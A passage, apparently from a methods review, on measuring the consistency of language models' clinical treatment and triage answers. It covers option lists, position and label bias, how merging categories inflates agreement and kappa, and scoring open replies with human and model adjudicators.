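Each additional wrong option lowers accuracy, but much of the drop occurs because a guess is less likely to be right on a longer list. The table shows the average accuracy of the 17 models on the journal cases in *CLEAR*. The corrected columns, calculated from the published figures, correct for guessing with (score − chance) / (1 − chance), the same form as kappa.

| Wrong options | Blind guess | Right answer chosen when listed | Corrected | "None of the above" chosen when right answer missing | Corrected |
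|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 71.1% | 42% | 55.8% | 12% |
| 2 | 33% | 59.3% | 39% | 36.8% | 5% |
| 3 | 25% | 52.5% | 37% | 26.0% | 1% |

After correction, accuracy falls by only 5 points when the number of wrong options rises from one to three. The ability to reject the whole list, already weak, almost disappears.

Long lists also give a model more positions to prefer. In *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (2026), reversing the options changed between 3.5% and 36% of answers on all but one of the image datasets. The 36% came from a small model that had to choose from the same ten classes every time. (On the remaining dataset, reversal changed 30% to 45%.)

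Padding a list with absurd options doesn't help either. The bird study also included an easy test on dogs, with wrong options from unrelated subjects. Both models rejected those lists almost every time but did badly when the wrong options were plausible. For a clinical list, a sensible rule is to include every option that a clinician would seriously defend in at least some cases, and no others.

### Order and labels

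Some models tend to choose a particular position or letter, whatever answer is there. D'Amario and colleagues tested small medical models on childhood hormone disorders and found an extreme example in ClinicalGPT-base-zh. It chose option A for 23 of 91 questions with one prompt, 69 with a slightly reworded prompt, and 46 when the researchers deleted the letters from the first prompt. Its accuracy was 20% each time, the same as guessing among five options. A model that favours A this strongly in every run will look very consistent.

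Deleting the letters does not solve the problem. Diabetica-7B gave matching answers on 70% of questions after the rewording, but on only 51% after the letters were deleted. Part of that drop comes from replies without a single clear choice, which rose from 1% to 12%. Agreement (kappa) between the versions with and without letters was below 0.4 for all six models.

A model's choice can vary with the order of the options, even when there are only two. D'Amario and colleagues showed HuatuoGPT-o1-8B two explanations, its own and the one in the question bank, for 59 questions it had answered wrongly. For 19 of the questions, the model preferred the question bank's explanation in one order but not in the other.

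Counting the chosen labels can reveal such a preference. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that answered 50 questions, choosing A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times, although the right answers were probably spread about evenly. Since D was always last, the count could not show whether the model favoured the letter or the position. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) separates the two for legal questions and finds that position matters more, though changing the labels affects how strong the preference is. A tester does not need to separate them, because moving the option texts between the labels stops either preference from consistently favouring one treatment.

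Option order often affects newer and larger models less. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options of a law school entrance exam changed 0.5% to 6.2% of leading models' answers and 25% to 30% of small models' answers. Neither group systematically favoured a position. However, GPT-5 scored 98.7% on one of the tests, and order matters little when the right answer is obvious. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models on medical questions and found that order affected mainly the smaller ones, but also Grok 4, a large model.

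A model may change its answer between runs even when the options stay in the same order, so the tester needs repeated runs in the same order to isolate the effect of shuffling. If 12% of pairs of runs disagree when the order is the same and 20% disagree when it differs, the order accounts for about 8 percentage points of the disagreement.

*Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models* reports shuffling the options of each multi-select question ten times. Rotating the list so that each option appears once in every position takes less computation. *PageRecall* takes a majority vote over three option orders, which raised accuracy from 0.854 to 0.902 by correcting two answers. Voting suits a product, but in a consistency test it would hide the disagreements the tester wants to count.

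Options that form a scale, such as levels of urgency, are easier to read in their natural order. Instead of shuffling them, the tester can present the scale once in each direction. *Stance Drift* (2026) did this with a scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and its main measure changed only slightly, from 0.570 to 0.584.

If a model drafts the list of options, the tester should shuffle that list too. According to *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), Llama models tend to put the right answer first when they write questions, and almost all the models tested rarely put it last.

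Each option's text should also be distinct enough to identify the option without its label. Warner and colleagues found that even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a short answer. Their program accepts an option's letter, its exact text, or both.

### Correcting a score by altering the choices

*Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues, 2025) proposes lowering a model's benchmark score if its answers depend on how the options are presented. The paper uses 26 versions of each five-option question from the US licensing exam, including the original, and every version contains the right answer. Some versions shuffle the options, some replace a wrong option with "None of the above", and others pair the right answer with a single wrong one.

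If *A* is the share of original questions a model answers correctly, and *F* is the share it answers correctly in all 26 versions, then

consistency index = 1 − (*A* − *F*)

corrected score = *A* × consistency index

The last column below, calculated from the published figures, is *F* divided by *A*, the share of originally correct answers that survived every change.

| Model | Original score | Correct in all versions | Consistency index | Corrected score | Correct answers that survived |
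|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 86% |
| BioMedical Llama3 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 42% |
| MedLlama3 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 24% |
| BioMistral | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 29% |

MedLlama3 came second to GPT-4o on the original questions, but fewer than a quarter of its correct answers stayed correct when the questions were changed. The index is flawed because it subtracts one score from the other, so a model with a low original score cannot drop much. For example, BioMistral gets a higher index than BioMedical Llama3, although fewer of its correct answers stayed correct.

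The method also gives no credit for choosing "None of the above". It needs a known right answer, which many treatment questions lack, and it cannot separate the effect of the options from ordinary variation unless the same version is run more than once. A tester can still use the shuffled versions to count how often the model chooses the same treatment.

### Explanation before or after the choice

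A model writes its reply from left to right, so an explanation can affect the choice only if it comes first, and it may help or hurt. In *CLEAR*, reasoning first improved accuracy for 12 of the 17 models on licensing questions but for only 7 on the journal cases. GPT-5.2 lost 10 to 13 percentage points on all three sets with three wrong options. But on average, reasoning first made models 2.4 to 8.5 points better at choosing "None of the above".

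These figures measure only accuracy. Reasoning before answering could make a model less consistent, because a longer text gives random sampling more chances to change the answer. It could also make the model more consistent, if the reasoning usually leads to the same answer. The tester has to measure which happens.

Every reply should give the reasoning and the answer in the same order, whichever order the tester picks. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B sometimes discussed the options before choosing and sometimes chose first, which mixes two formats in one set of results. Separate fields for the reasoning and the answer prevent this. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* describes a format with the rationale field first, and its program could read all 12,000 replies, with up to four attempts for each. The tester should also check by hand for replies where the reasoning supports one option but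 the answer field contains another.

### A poor list rewritten

For the invented patient from the first section, whose pancreatic tumour surrounds much of a major vein but has not spread, a poor prompt might be:

> What is the best management? Reply with one letter only.
>
> A. Surgery
> B. Chemotherapy
> C. Chemotherapy and/or radiation
> D. Further tests
> E. Other

A better version:

> Which cancer treatment should this patient start first? Draining the bile duct does not count as cancer treatment. Explain your reasoning in up to 100 words, then give the letter and text of one option. The list may not contain the best answer. If so, choose "A different treatment". Choose "Cannot decide" only if a missing fact could change your choice.
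>
> A. An operation to remove the tumour
> B. Chemotherapy, with an operation planned if the cancer does not progress
> C. Chemotherapy, with no operation planned
> D. Radiation therapy, alone or together with chemotherapy
> E. No cancer treatment for now, only monitoring or relief of symptoms
> F. A different treatment (name it)
> G. Cannot decide without a missing fact (name the fact)

"Best management" could mean the next step or the whole plan, so two runs with the same plan could give different letters. The new question is only about the first treatment. The sentence about the bile duct keeps a run that mentions drainage from being placed under "A different treatment".

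The old B and C overlapped because chemotherapy alone fitted both. The new B and C separate chemotherapy before a possible operation from chemotherapy when no operation is being considered, a distinction that the tumour board categories lost. Option E covers a decision not to treat the cancer, which the old list left out.

The model could choose "Further tests" in any doubtful case. Option G replaces it and requires the model to name the missing fact, so the tester can distinguish an answer that calls for a new scan from one that calls for a blood test. Option F replaces "Other" and requires the model to name a treatment. If the same treatment appears there in several runs, it belongs on the list as its own option.

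The reply now includes the model's reasoning, which records any reservations. It also gives both the letter and the text of the chosen option, so a program can detect a mismatch. The seven texts should rotate through the seven letters across the test, with more than one run for each order. Because the letters change, the instructions should refer to F and G by their wording, as above.

The more precise wording of the new list may also increase cueing, because option B spells out a staged plan that the model might not have generated without the list.

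## How a list of options can raise or lower measured agreement

A list of options determines which differences between replies a test can record. If a model recommends two different chemotherapy regimens in two runs, the test records a disagreement when the question is open, but a match when the list has a single entry for chemotherapy. The list may also change what the model recommends. Both effects change the consistency figure, and simple arithmetic is enough to separate them.

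### The chance that two runs agree

Suppose that a model gives answer *i* for a particular patient with probability *p*ᵢ. Two runs in fresh sessions do not influence each other, so the chance that both give answer *i* is *p*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ. The runs agree if both give answer 1, or both give answer 2, and so on. Only one of these can happen at a time, so the chances add up:

agreement = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₙ²

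Raw agreement is an estimate of this sum. More runs make the estimate less noisy but do not raise or lower it on average.

Now merge two answers, with probabilities *a* and *b*, into one category. Separately they contributed *a*² + *b*² to the sum. Together they contribute

(*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab*

Merging two answers never lowers agreement, because *a* and *b* are probabilities and so 2*ab* cannot be negative. The extra 2*ab* is the chance that one run gives the first answer and the other gives the second, which counts as a disagreement before the merger and a match afterwards.

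The same holds for any set of real replies, without assumptions about probabilities, because merging categories can turn a mismatched pair into a match but not the reverse. Merging therefore cannot lower average agreement across patients or the share of patients for whom all runs are identical.

A list also sets a minimum level of agreement, which open answers don't have. With *k* options, the sum of squares is smallest, at 1/*k*, when the model chooses all of them equally often. Over many runs, if a model chooses at random, pairs of its answers will match half the time with two options and 20% of the time with five.

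*The imitation game*, a study of sarcoma cases, submitted each of five cases to four models 21 times. For one patient, DeepSeek-R1 produced ten different recommendations, and the most frequent appeared in nine of the 21 runs. Raw agreement was therefore between 18.6% and 20%, about what random choice from a five-option list would give. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same recommendation in all 21 runs of each case, so merging categories could not have raised its agreement.

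### One patient, three agreement figures

In the invented example below, a model gives four different answers to an open question about one patient. It recommends drug regimen one in 40% of runs, regimen two in 30%, surgery in 20%, and a staging laparoscopy (a keyhole operation to look for spread that scans have missed) in 10%. The next column sorts the same replies into three broad categories. The last column shows what the model chooses when the prompt lists those categories as options.

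| Category | Open replies | Same replies, merged | Replies with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | regimen one 0.4, regimen two 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Surgery | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Further evaluation | staging laparoscopy 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Agreement** | **0.30** | **0.54** | **0.82** |

The three figures come straight from the formula:

- 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30
- 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54
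- 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

The rise from 0.30 to 0.54 comes from coarsening. The replies are unchanged, and the gain of 0.24 is the chance that the two runs name different regimens (2 × 0.4 × 0.3). The rise from 0.54 to 0.82 comes from a change in the model's behaviour, since it recommends chemotherapy more often when the list is in the prompt.

A reported figure of 82% would be correct for the listed answers, but it would not mean that the model gives a doctor the same advice four times out of five, because the open replies match less than a third of the time. Stricter measures widen the relative gap. If a tester makes three runs and counts agreement only when all three answers match, the formula uses cubes instead of squares, and the three figures become 10%, 35% and 73%.

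Most studies lack the middle column. To fill it, a tester has to ask the open question and then sort the replies into the list's categories. Without it, the tester can measure the total rise of 52 points but cannot tell that 24 of those points came from coarsening and 28 from changed behaviour.

### When merging answers is harmless

Merging answers does no harm if each would lead to the same care for the patient. The fairer consistency figure for the same replies can therefore depend on the decision being made. In the example, 0.54 is fairer for a referral, because both regimens mean an appointment with an oncologist. For ordering the drugs, 0.30 is fairer, because one regimen may be too toxic for a frail patient.

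In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026) compared the recommendations of two models, both run on an ordinary laptop, with those of a hospital's tumour board for 17 patients. One model, gemma-3-12b, matched the board on whether treatment should aim to cure in 16 cases (94%), but put the same treatment first in only six (35%). These figures measure agreement with the board, not between runs, but broader categories can raise both kinds of agreement in the same way. Someone planning palliative care services might reasonably use the first figure, while a patient about to start treatment would care about the second.

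The effect on measured agreement can also be modest. In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, the model's majority answer matched the German guidelines completely in 21 of 30 cases. In four more, the overall strategy was right but a detail differed, such as the class of drug, the order of treatments or their duration. Ignoring those details would raise the match from 70% to 83%. Whether that is harmless depends on the detail. A different order of treatments can change the operation date, while a missing request for a molecular test may be easy to correct later.

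### How a list changes the model's answers

Coarsening can only raise agreement or leave it unchanged, but changed behaviour can raise or lower it in several ways. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Route | Open answers | Agreement | Answers with the list | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cueing towards the leading answer | chemotherapy 0.7, surgery 0.2, further evaluation 0.1 | 0.54 | chemotherapy 0.9, surgery 0.1 | 0.82 |
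| Cueing towards an alternative | chemotherapy 1.0 | 1.00 | chemotherapy 0.8, surgery 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Excluding conditional answers | emergency department 0.5, conditional 0.4, doctor tomorrow 0.1 | 0.42 | emergency department 0.83, doctor tomorrow 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Preference for a position or label | chemotherapy 0.5, surgery 0.5 | 0.50 | first option 0.9, second option 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Forced choice between neighbours | "be seen today" 1.0 | 1.00 | emergency department now 0.5, doctor within two days 0.5 | 0.50 |

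A list of options can cue a model with answers it might not have produced unprompted. Research on accuracy suggests that this matters. In *ROUNDS* (2026), seven models answered 76.9% of medical questions correctly with options and 57.0% without. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the accuracy of twelve models fell by 31.3 percentage points when the options were removed. Part of both gaps comes from lucky guesses, which are much more likely with a list.

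Neither result shows how a list of options affects consistency. Naming the treatment that the model already favours may lead the remaining runs to choose it too, which would raise agreement. But if the list names a plausible alternative that the model would rarely have mentioned, some runs may switch to it and lower agreement.

A fixed list of options can exclude conditional answers. For example, "go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" fits neither "emergency department" nor "doctor tomorrow". In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues found by keyword search that 60% of free-text triage answers made more urgent care conditional on information the model had not been given.

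The example in the table assumes that the tester drops the conditional replies and counts the rest. More often, the tester requires the model to always choose an option. If every conditional reply then becomes "emergency department", the shares become 0.9 and 0.1 and agreement rises to 0.82. If they all become "doctor tomorrow", the shares are even and agreement is 0.50. Both values are higher than the original 0.42, and the record no longer shows that some answers depended on missing information.

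A model's preference for an option's position or label can raise or lower measured agreement. When a model does not clearly favor either of two treatments, it may choose whichever is listed first. Suppose it picks the first option in 90% of runs, regardless of which treatment that is. If the order never changes, two runs agree 82% of the time. If the tester reverses the order for the second run, the runs agree on a treatment only when one picks the first option and the other picks the second, so agreement drops to 18% (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

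Repeated runs with the options in one order cannot show whether that order affects a model's answers. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, gave GPT-4.1 mini 100 general-knowledge questions four times each, at temperature zero and with the options in the same order. Its answers were identical in all four runs on every question. When they rotated the options through every position on a larger set of 1,140 questions, the model's answer changed at least once on 20% of them. Llama-3.1-8B gave identical answers in the repeated runs on 90 of the 100 questions, but its answer changed under rotation on 55% of the larger set.

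A model can also favor an option for its content, such as "see a doctor within two days", and choose it for many different patients. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) distinguished this from a preference for position by showing three small models four triage options in every possible order. The recommendation stayed constant while its letter changed, which indicates a preference for content. Shuffling the options does not remove this preference, so a model that has it will look consistent in any order.

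A list lowers agreement when it splits one of the model's answers across several categories. Splitting a category is the reverse of merging, so by the same proof it can never raise agreement. Suppose the model always advises that a patient be seen today, but the list offers only "emergency department now" and "doctor within two days". The advice falls between the two options, and small differences in the wording of the model's reasoning may decide which one it picks.

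Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues saw a drop of this kind with an asthma case. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text runs, but in only four of 25 when it had to choose a letter. Even if the other 21 runs all gave the same letter, raw agreement would be only 72%. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text runs and in none of the 25 with letters. It may have been equally consistent in both formats, in which case comparing consistency figures alone would have missed the change in advice.

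Several of these effects can occur in one test and cancel out. A list might merge two drug regimens, which raises agreement, and also split a staged plan between "chemotherapy" and "surgery", which lowers it. An unchanged overall figure therefore does not prove that the list had no effect.

### Why kappa does not remove the problem

Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for a short list of options. It is calculated from the categories the tester has chosen, so it changes when those categories change.

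In an invented example, a model is run twice on each of ten patients with pancreatic cancer. It can answer A, chemotherapy followed by surgery; B, chemotherapy without surgery; or C, immediate surgery. Both runs give A for three patients, B for another three, and C for another three. For the last patient, one run gives A and the other gives B.

| Categories | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
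|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C separate | 0.90 | 0.335 | 0.85 |
| A and C merged ("an operation at some point") | 0.90 | 0.545 | 0.78 |
| A and B merged ("chemotherapy first") | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

With A, B and C as separate categories, the 20 answers are seven A, seven B and six C, so expected agreement is 0.35² + 0.35² + 0.30² = 0.335 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.335) / (1 − 0.335) = 0.85. No patient received one A and one C, so merging those categories removes no disagreement. It lowers kappa because it raises expected agreement. Merging A with B removes the only disagreement and raises kappa to 1.

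Merging these options hides disagreement about whether the patient will have an operation to remove the tumour. Jo and colleagues merged options in this way in the tumour board study by filing every staged plan under its first treatment.

Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, proves that this is not a quirk of one example. For nearly any table with three or more categories, at least one merger raises kappa and at least one lowers it. Which of the two happens depends on the pair of categories. Kappa rises if

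(observed disagreement between the two categories) / (disagreement expected between them by chance) > 1 − kappa

The right-hand side is the same ratio for the whole table. Merging two categories therefore raises kappa if disagreements between them are more frequent, relative to chance, than disagreements across the whole table.

Warrens illustrates this with data from 1960, in which 200 pairs of parents each chose one of three personality descriptions for their oldest child. The raw agreement figures below come from adding up the matching cells in the published tables.

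| Descriptions merged | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.492 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.82 | 0.308 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.80 | 0.524 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.78 | 0.560 |

Every merger necessarily raises raw agreement, but the one that raises it most is the only one that lowers kappa. With more categories, kappa can vary widely. In a table of the occupations of 3,500 British fathers and sons, successive mergers of five classes can raise kappa from 0.182 to 0.406 or lower it to −0.282. Warrens warns against merging categories for statistical reasons alone, because the new scale may be more reliable but make less sense. Anyone who chooses the categories of a clinical test after seeing the replies can raise or lower measured agreement in the same way.

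Kappa can also be respectable when a model and a board differ seriously on treatment. For gemma-3-12b in the head and neck study, the published counts give a kappa of 0.77 for the choice between curative and palliative treatment, though this figure is very uncertain with only 17 patients. It does not reflect agreement on the specific treatment, and the model and the board put the same treatment first in only about a third of cases.

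The raw agreement and kappa values that Jo and colleagues report imply an expected chance agreement, (raw agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa), of about 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.44 for GPT-4o. This value would be 0.20 for a model that used all five options equally and 0.50 for one that used only two equally. The models' answers were therefore about as concentrated as an even choice between two options. The board's decisions were even more concentrated, at 0.57.

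Kappa corrects for the agreement that comes from this uneven use of the list, but not for the list's effect on the answer for each patient. For example, a model might favour chemotherapy for half the patients in a group and surgery for the other half. With an open question, it gives the favoured answer in 70% of runs, so agreement is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, expected agreement is 0.50, and kappa is 0.16. If the list raises that share to 90% for each patient, agreement rises to 0.82, expected agreement stays at 0.50, and kappa rises to 0.64, although the patients and the model are the same.

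A preference for the first option can produce the same result. Suppose a model picks the first option 90% of the time, regardless of the patient. If chemotherapy comes first for everyone, expected and observed agreement are both 0.82, and kappa is correctly zero. But a careful tester might list chemotherapy first for half the patients and surgery first for the rest, then keep each patient's order the same across repeated runs. The model's answers now differ between patients because the order differs. Expected agreement falls to 0.50, and kappa is again 0.64. The tester could detect this only by running the same case with the options in different orders.

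Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. Open answers can differ in so many ways that chance matches are rare, so there is almost nothing to correct for. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* gives this as the reason its kappa values are close to simple percentages. For pancreatic cancer, where eight of ten recommendations matched the guidelines, it reports a kappa of 0.80.

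Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, measured agreement with and without answer options. They asked three models questions about everyday culture in eight languages and compared the answers across languages, not across repeated runs. The agreement expected by chance was about 0.25 with four options and below 0.01 without options. For Gemma-2-27B, removing the options lowered raw agreement from 0.686 to about 0.24 and kappa, which corrects for chance, from 0.581 to 0.237. The correction narrowed the gap between the formats from about 45 points to 34. Part of the remaining gap may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted an open answer as a disagreement if their matching rules could not pair it with another.

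Adding a list of options can raise raw agreement while lowering kappa. Suppose a model's open answers agree 60% of the time with almost no chance agreement, so kappa is also about 0.60. With a list, raw agreement rises to 75%, but chance agreement rises to 50%, so kappa falls to (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50. The list would then appear to make the model more consistent if a study reported only raw agreement, but less consistent if it reported only kappa.

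## How to score open answers so that the comparison is fair

A program can read an option label almost without error, but an adjudicator has to interpret an open reply. This puts open answers at a disadvantage, because the adjudicator can score two of them as different when they give the same advice. One run may recommend a "Whipple procedure" and the next "removal of the head of the pancreas", which is the same operation. The adjudicator may also put one of the replies in the wrong category by mistake.

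### What adjudicator errors do to agreement

Suppose a model gives a patient the same advice in every run, so its true agreement is 1. An adjudicator reads each reply separately and puts a random 10% of them into the same wrong category. Two replies then match if the adjudicator categorizes both correctly (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both wrongly (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so measured agreement is 0.82. With fixed options, automatic scoring would give the same model an agreement of 1, and the options would seem to have raised consistency by 18 points.

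| Replies in the wrong category | Two runs match | Four runs all match |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.41 |

The loss is smaller for a model whose advice really varies. With two categories and an error rate *e* that is the same in both directions,

measured agreement = 0.5 + (1 − 2*e*)² × (true agreement − 0.5)

An error rate of 10% therefore lowers measured agreement to 0.70 when true agreement is 0.82. A tester who knows the error rate can use the formula in reverse to estimate true agreement, provided the errors are independent.

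Scoring errors that favour one category can raise measured agreement. Suppose half of a model's replies recommend surgery first and half recommend chemotherapy first, so true agreement is 0.50. If the adjudicator classifies half of the surgery replies as chemotherapy, perhaps because they mention chemotherapy after the operation, the shares become 0.75 for chemotherapy and 0.25 for surgery, and measured agreement rises to 0.625.

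An adjudicator can also read two replies side by side and decide whether they match. This takes one judgement per pair instead of two, so a 10% error rate lowers a perfectly consistent model's score by 10 points instead of 18. But the number of comparisons per case grows quickly, from six with four runs to 45 with ten.

### Exact matching

The simplest method counts two replies as the same only if their text is identical. It never merges two different plans, but it almost always fails to match equivalent replies longer than a word, and often fails with single words too.

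Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had five models fill one gap in each of thousands of German exam-style statements. The prompt asked for only the missing word or short term. The researchers deliberately included 3,040 questions in their 3,800-question benchmark on which no model had reproduced the reference answer exactly. Exact matching would mark every answer to those 3,040 questions wrong, yet physicians judged 59.2% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to them correct.

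Exact matching causes the same problem in a consistency test. If one run answers "vitamin K" and the next answers "phylloquinone", its chemical name, the test records a disagreement. A list of synonyms helps, but someone has to write it, and it will not cover answers written as whole sentences.

### Human grouping by meaning

Clinicians can judge whether two differently worded replies would lead to the same care. Their review is slow and expensive, and the result depends on how the researchers define a match.

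Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, defined consistency by what the patient would do. They asked three models 150 patients' questions about breathing and lung problems in early July 2026, and asked them again in new conversations about ten days later. Physicians who did not know which model they were reading compared the two replies to each question. They called a pair consistent if the replies differed only in wording or secondary information, "clinically meaningfully different" if the urgency, treatment or medication advice differed enough to change the patient's behaviour, and contradictory if the recommendations were incompatible.

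| Model | Consistent pairs | Meaningfully different | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 141 (94.0%) | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 134 (89.3%) | 13 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 | 127 (84.7%) | 18 | 5 |

So open answers can score high on consistency when the scoring ignores wording. (Some of the differences may come from changes to the services between the two rounds, which the researchers could not see.)

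The physicians also needed a rule for conditional answers. When a reply contained several recommendations, they recorded the urgency it recommended for the symptoms in the question and ignored advice that depended on symptoms the patient had not mentioned. "See a doctor within two days, but call an ambulance if your lips turn blue" would count as a visit within two days. This rule let them score replies that would not fit a list of options. However, two replies with quite different emergency warnings can receive the same urgency level, so the physicians scored warning signs separately.

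Two physicians independently rated each of the 900 replies. They agreed well on urgency (weighted kappa 0.89) and on whether a reply was clinically acceptable (0.86). Xiao and colleagues do not report agreement for the comparison of pairs, which the consistency results depend on. ChatGPT-5.5 had only nine inconsistent pairs. If the physicians wrongly judged 3% of the matching pairs to be inconsistent, about four of those nine would be mistakes.

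In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, Gandini, Lindskog and colleagues (2026) used a stricter definition. Three people each submitted the same nine questions about bone stress injuries to five chatbots, using separate devices and either new accounts or private browser windows. Two reviewers compared each chatbot's three replies to each question. They gave 1 point for substantial differences in meaning, 2 for minor variations in phrasing or emphasis, and 3 for nearly identical content.

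ChatGPT-5 had the highest average, 2.56, and Microsoft Copilot the lowest, 1.89. These averages cannot be converted into a share of matching runs, because three replies that give the same advice in different words could receive a 2, although Xiao and colleagues would count them as consistent. The averages also rest on very few ratings. If each one pools 18 ratings (nine questions and two reviewers), the gap between Claude 4, at 2.17, and Perplexity and Gemini 2.5, both at 2.22, is a single point from one reviewer.

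The two reviewers agreed almost perfectly, with 0.95 on Gwet's AC2, another measure that corrects for chance. But the version used here is lenient, because it counts a 2 from one reviewer and a 3 from the other as three-quarters agreement. On the three questions for which an expert panel had earlier reached full consensus, their agreement was only 0.66 (95% interval 0.22 to 1.00).

### Model adjudicators

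A language model can sort thousands of replies at low cost, and the best ones now make about as many errors as a single physician. Philipp and colleagues had ten physicians and nine models judge whether answers were correct. All ten physicians rated the same 200 questions, so the researchers could measure how well each physician matched the majority of the other nine. The table shows the physicians' result alongside those of four of the models.

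| Rater | Agreement with the physicians' majority | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One physician (average) | 88.3% | 0.709 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8% | 0.694 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 84.5% | 0.616 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.0% | 0.558 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.2% | 0.327 |

Even the best rater's errors would distort a consistency test. If it mislabelled 12% of replies at random between two categories, a perfectly consistent model would appear to agree with itself only 79% of the time. The real drop in agreement is probably smaller, because a rater may make the same mistake on every run of a case. Judging correctness is also a different task from sorting replies by treatment, so error rates from one may not apply to the other.

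Adding raters did not help much. A majority vote by the best combination of five models reached a kappa of 0.695, compared with 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone.

Four of the five models that rated their own answers rated them 8 to 16 percentage points higher than raters from other model families did. This bias may not affect judgements of whether two replies match, but a tester can easily avoid the risk by choosing an adjudicator from a different family than the model being tested.

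Model adjudicators also rarely decline to judge an answer. The median physician declined to judge 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini never declined. A tester therefore cannot rely on such an adjudicator to flag the answers that need a second look.

#### When the adjudicator checks itself

*Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries* (Johnson and Gaissmaier, 2026) reports very high agreement between model raters. The researchers tested 35 models in two waves (2025 and 2026) on 142 recommendations of the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that assesses screening tests, preventive medicines and counselling. Simulated patients asked whether they should have a particular service, and GPT-4.1 mini judged whether each reply matched the official recommendation.

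GPT-4.1 mini rated all the answers twice, with a kappa between the two sets of ratings of 0.889 in the first wave and 0.937 in the second. Johnson and Gaissmaier call this interrater reliability, but both raters were the same model, so the figures measure how consistent it was with itself. No person checked whether its judgements were right, and if it misread cautious advice in the same way both times, the error would not lower kappa.

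Rating every reply twice is still useful because it gives a rough minimum for the agreement lost to adjudicator error. In the first wave, GPT-4.1 mini rated 220 of 3,976 replies (5.5%) differently the second time. With this adjudicator, even a model that returned identical text in every run would lose about 5.5 points of measured agreement, and changes in wording would probably add to the loss.

Johnson and Gaissmaier left these contradictory ratings out of their main results and found much the same pattern when they used either full set. Leaving them out would be riskier in a consistency test, because it would remove the replies that are hardest to classify.

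#### The adjudicator's categories

An adjudicator's categories can hide differences between replies, just as a list of options can. In the first wave, GPT-4.1 mini classified 55.1% of replies as matching the official recommendation. It also sorted the replies into four categories: for the service, against it, equivocal or urging the user to seek more information, and not enough evidence. It put 98% of them in the equivocal category. If a tester measured consistency with those categories, two runs would match at least 96% of the time (0.98²), even if the replies recommended different things.

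The same study also asked a fixed-options question, in which models had to give a grade on the task force's scale. The scale has five grades: A and B for recommended services, C for services that depend on the individual, D for services the task force advises against, and I for insufficient evidence.

| Wave | Open advice matched the recommendation | Grade matched the official grade |
|---|---|---|
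| 2025 | 55.1% | 62.9% |
| 2026 | 67.7% | 79.7% |

Johnson and Gaissmaier suggest that the grades matched more often because a model cannot equivocate when it has to give one. That is plausible, but the prompts also differed in that one asked for advice to a particular person and the other for a rating on an official scale. The results also depend on what the adjudicator counts as a match. Open advice matched most often for grade C services (91.8% and 94.9% in the two waves), where the official recommendation is to decide case by case, so a cautious reply matches almost automatically. All these figures measure agreement with the task force, not consistency between runs.

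The adjudicator's instructions can also merge different treatments. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical question answering, tells a model to group answers that recommend the same drug or class of drug, so two replies that name different drugs from one class count as the same. The researchers note that several groupings can be valid, and they leave large-scale checks by human experts to future work.

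When the adjudicator sorts open replies into the list's categories, it also needs a category for replies that fit none of them. Sorting the replies again into finer categories shows how much replies in the same list category differ.

### Mutual entailment and semantic entropy

Some methods group replies without categories set in advance. One of them, mutual entailment, puts two replies in the same group only if each *entails* the other, meaning that whenever either is true, the other must be true too. "Surgery followed by chemotherapy" and "an operation first, then chemotherapy" pass this test.

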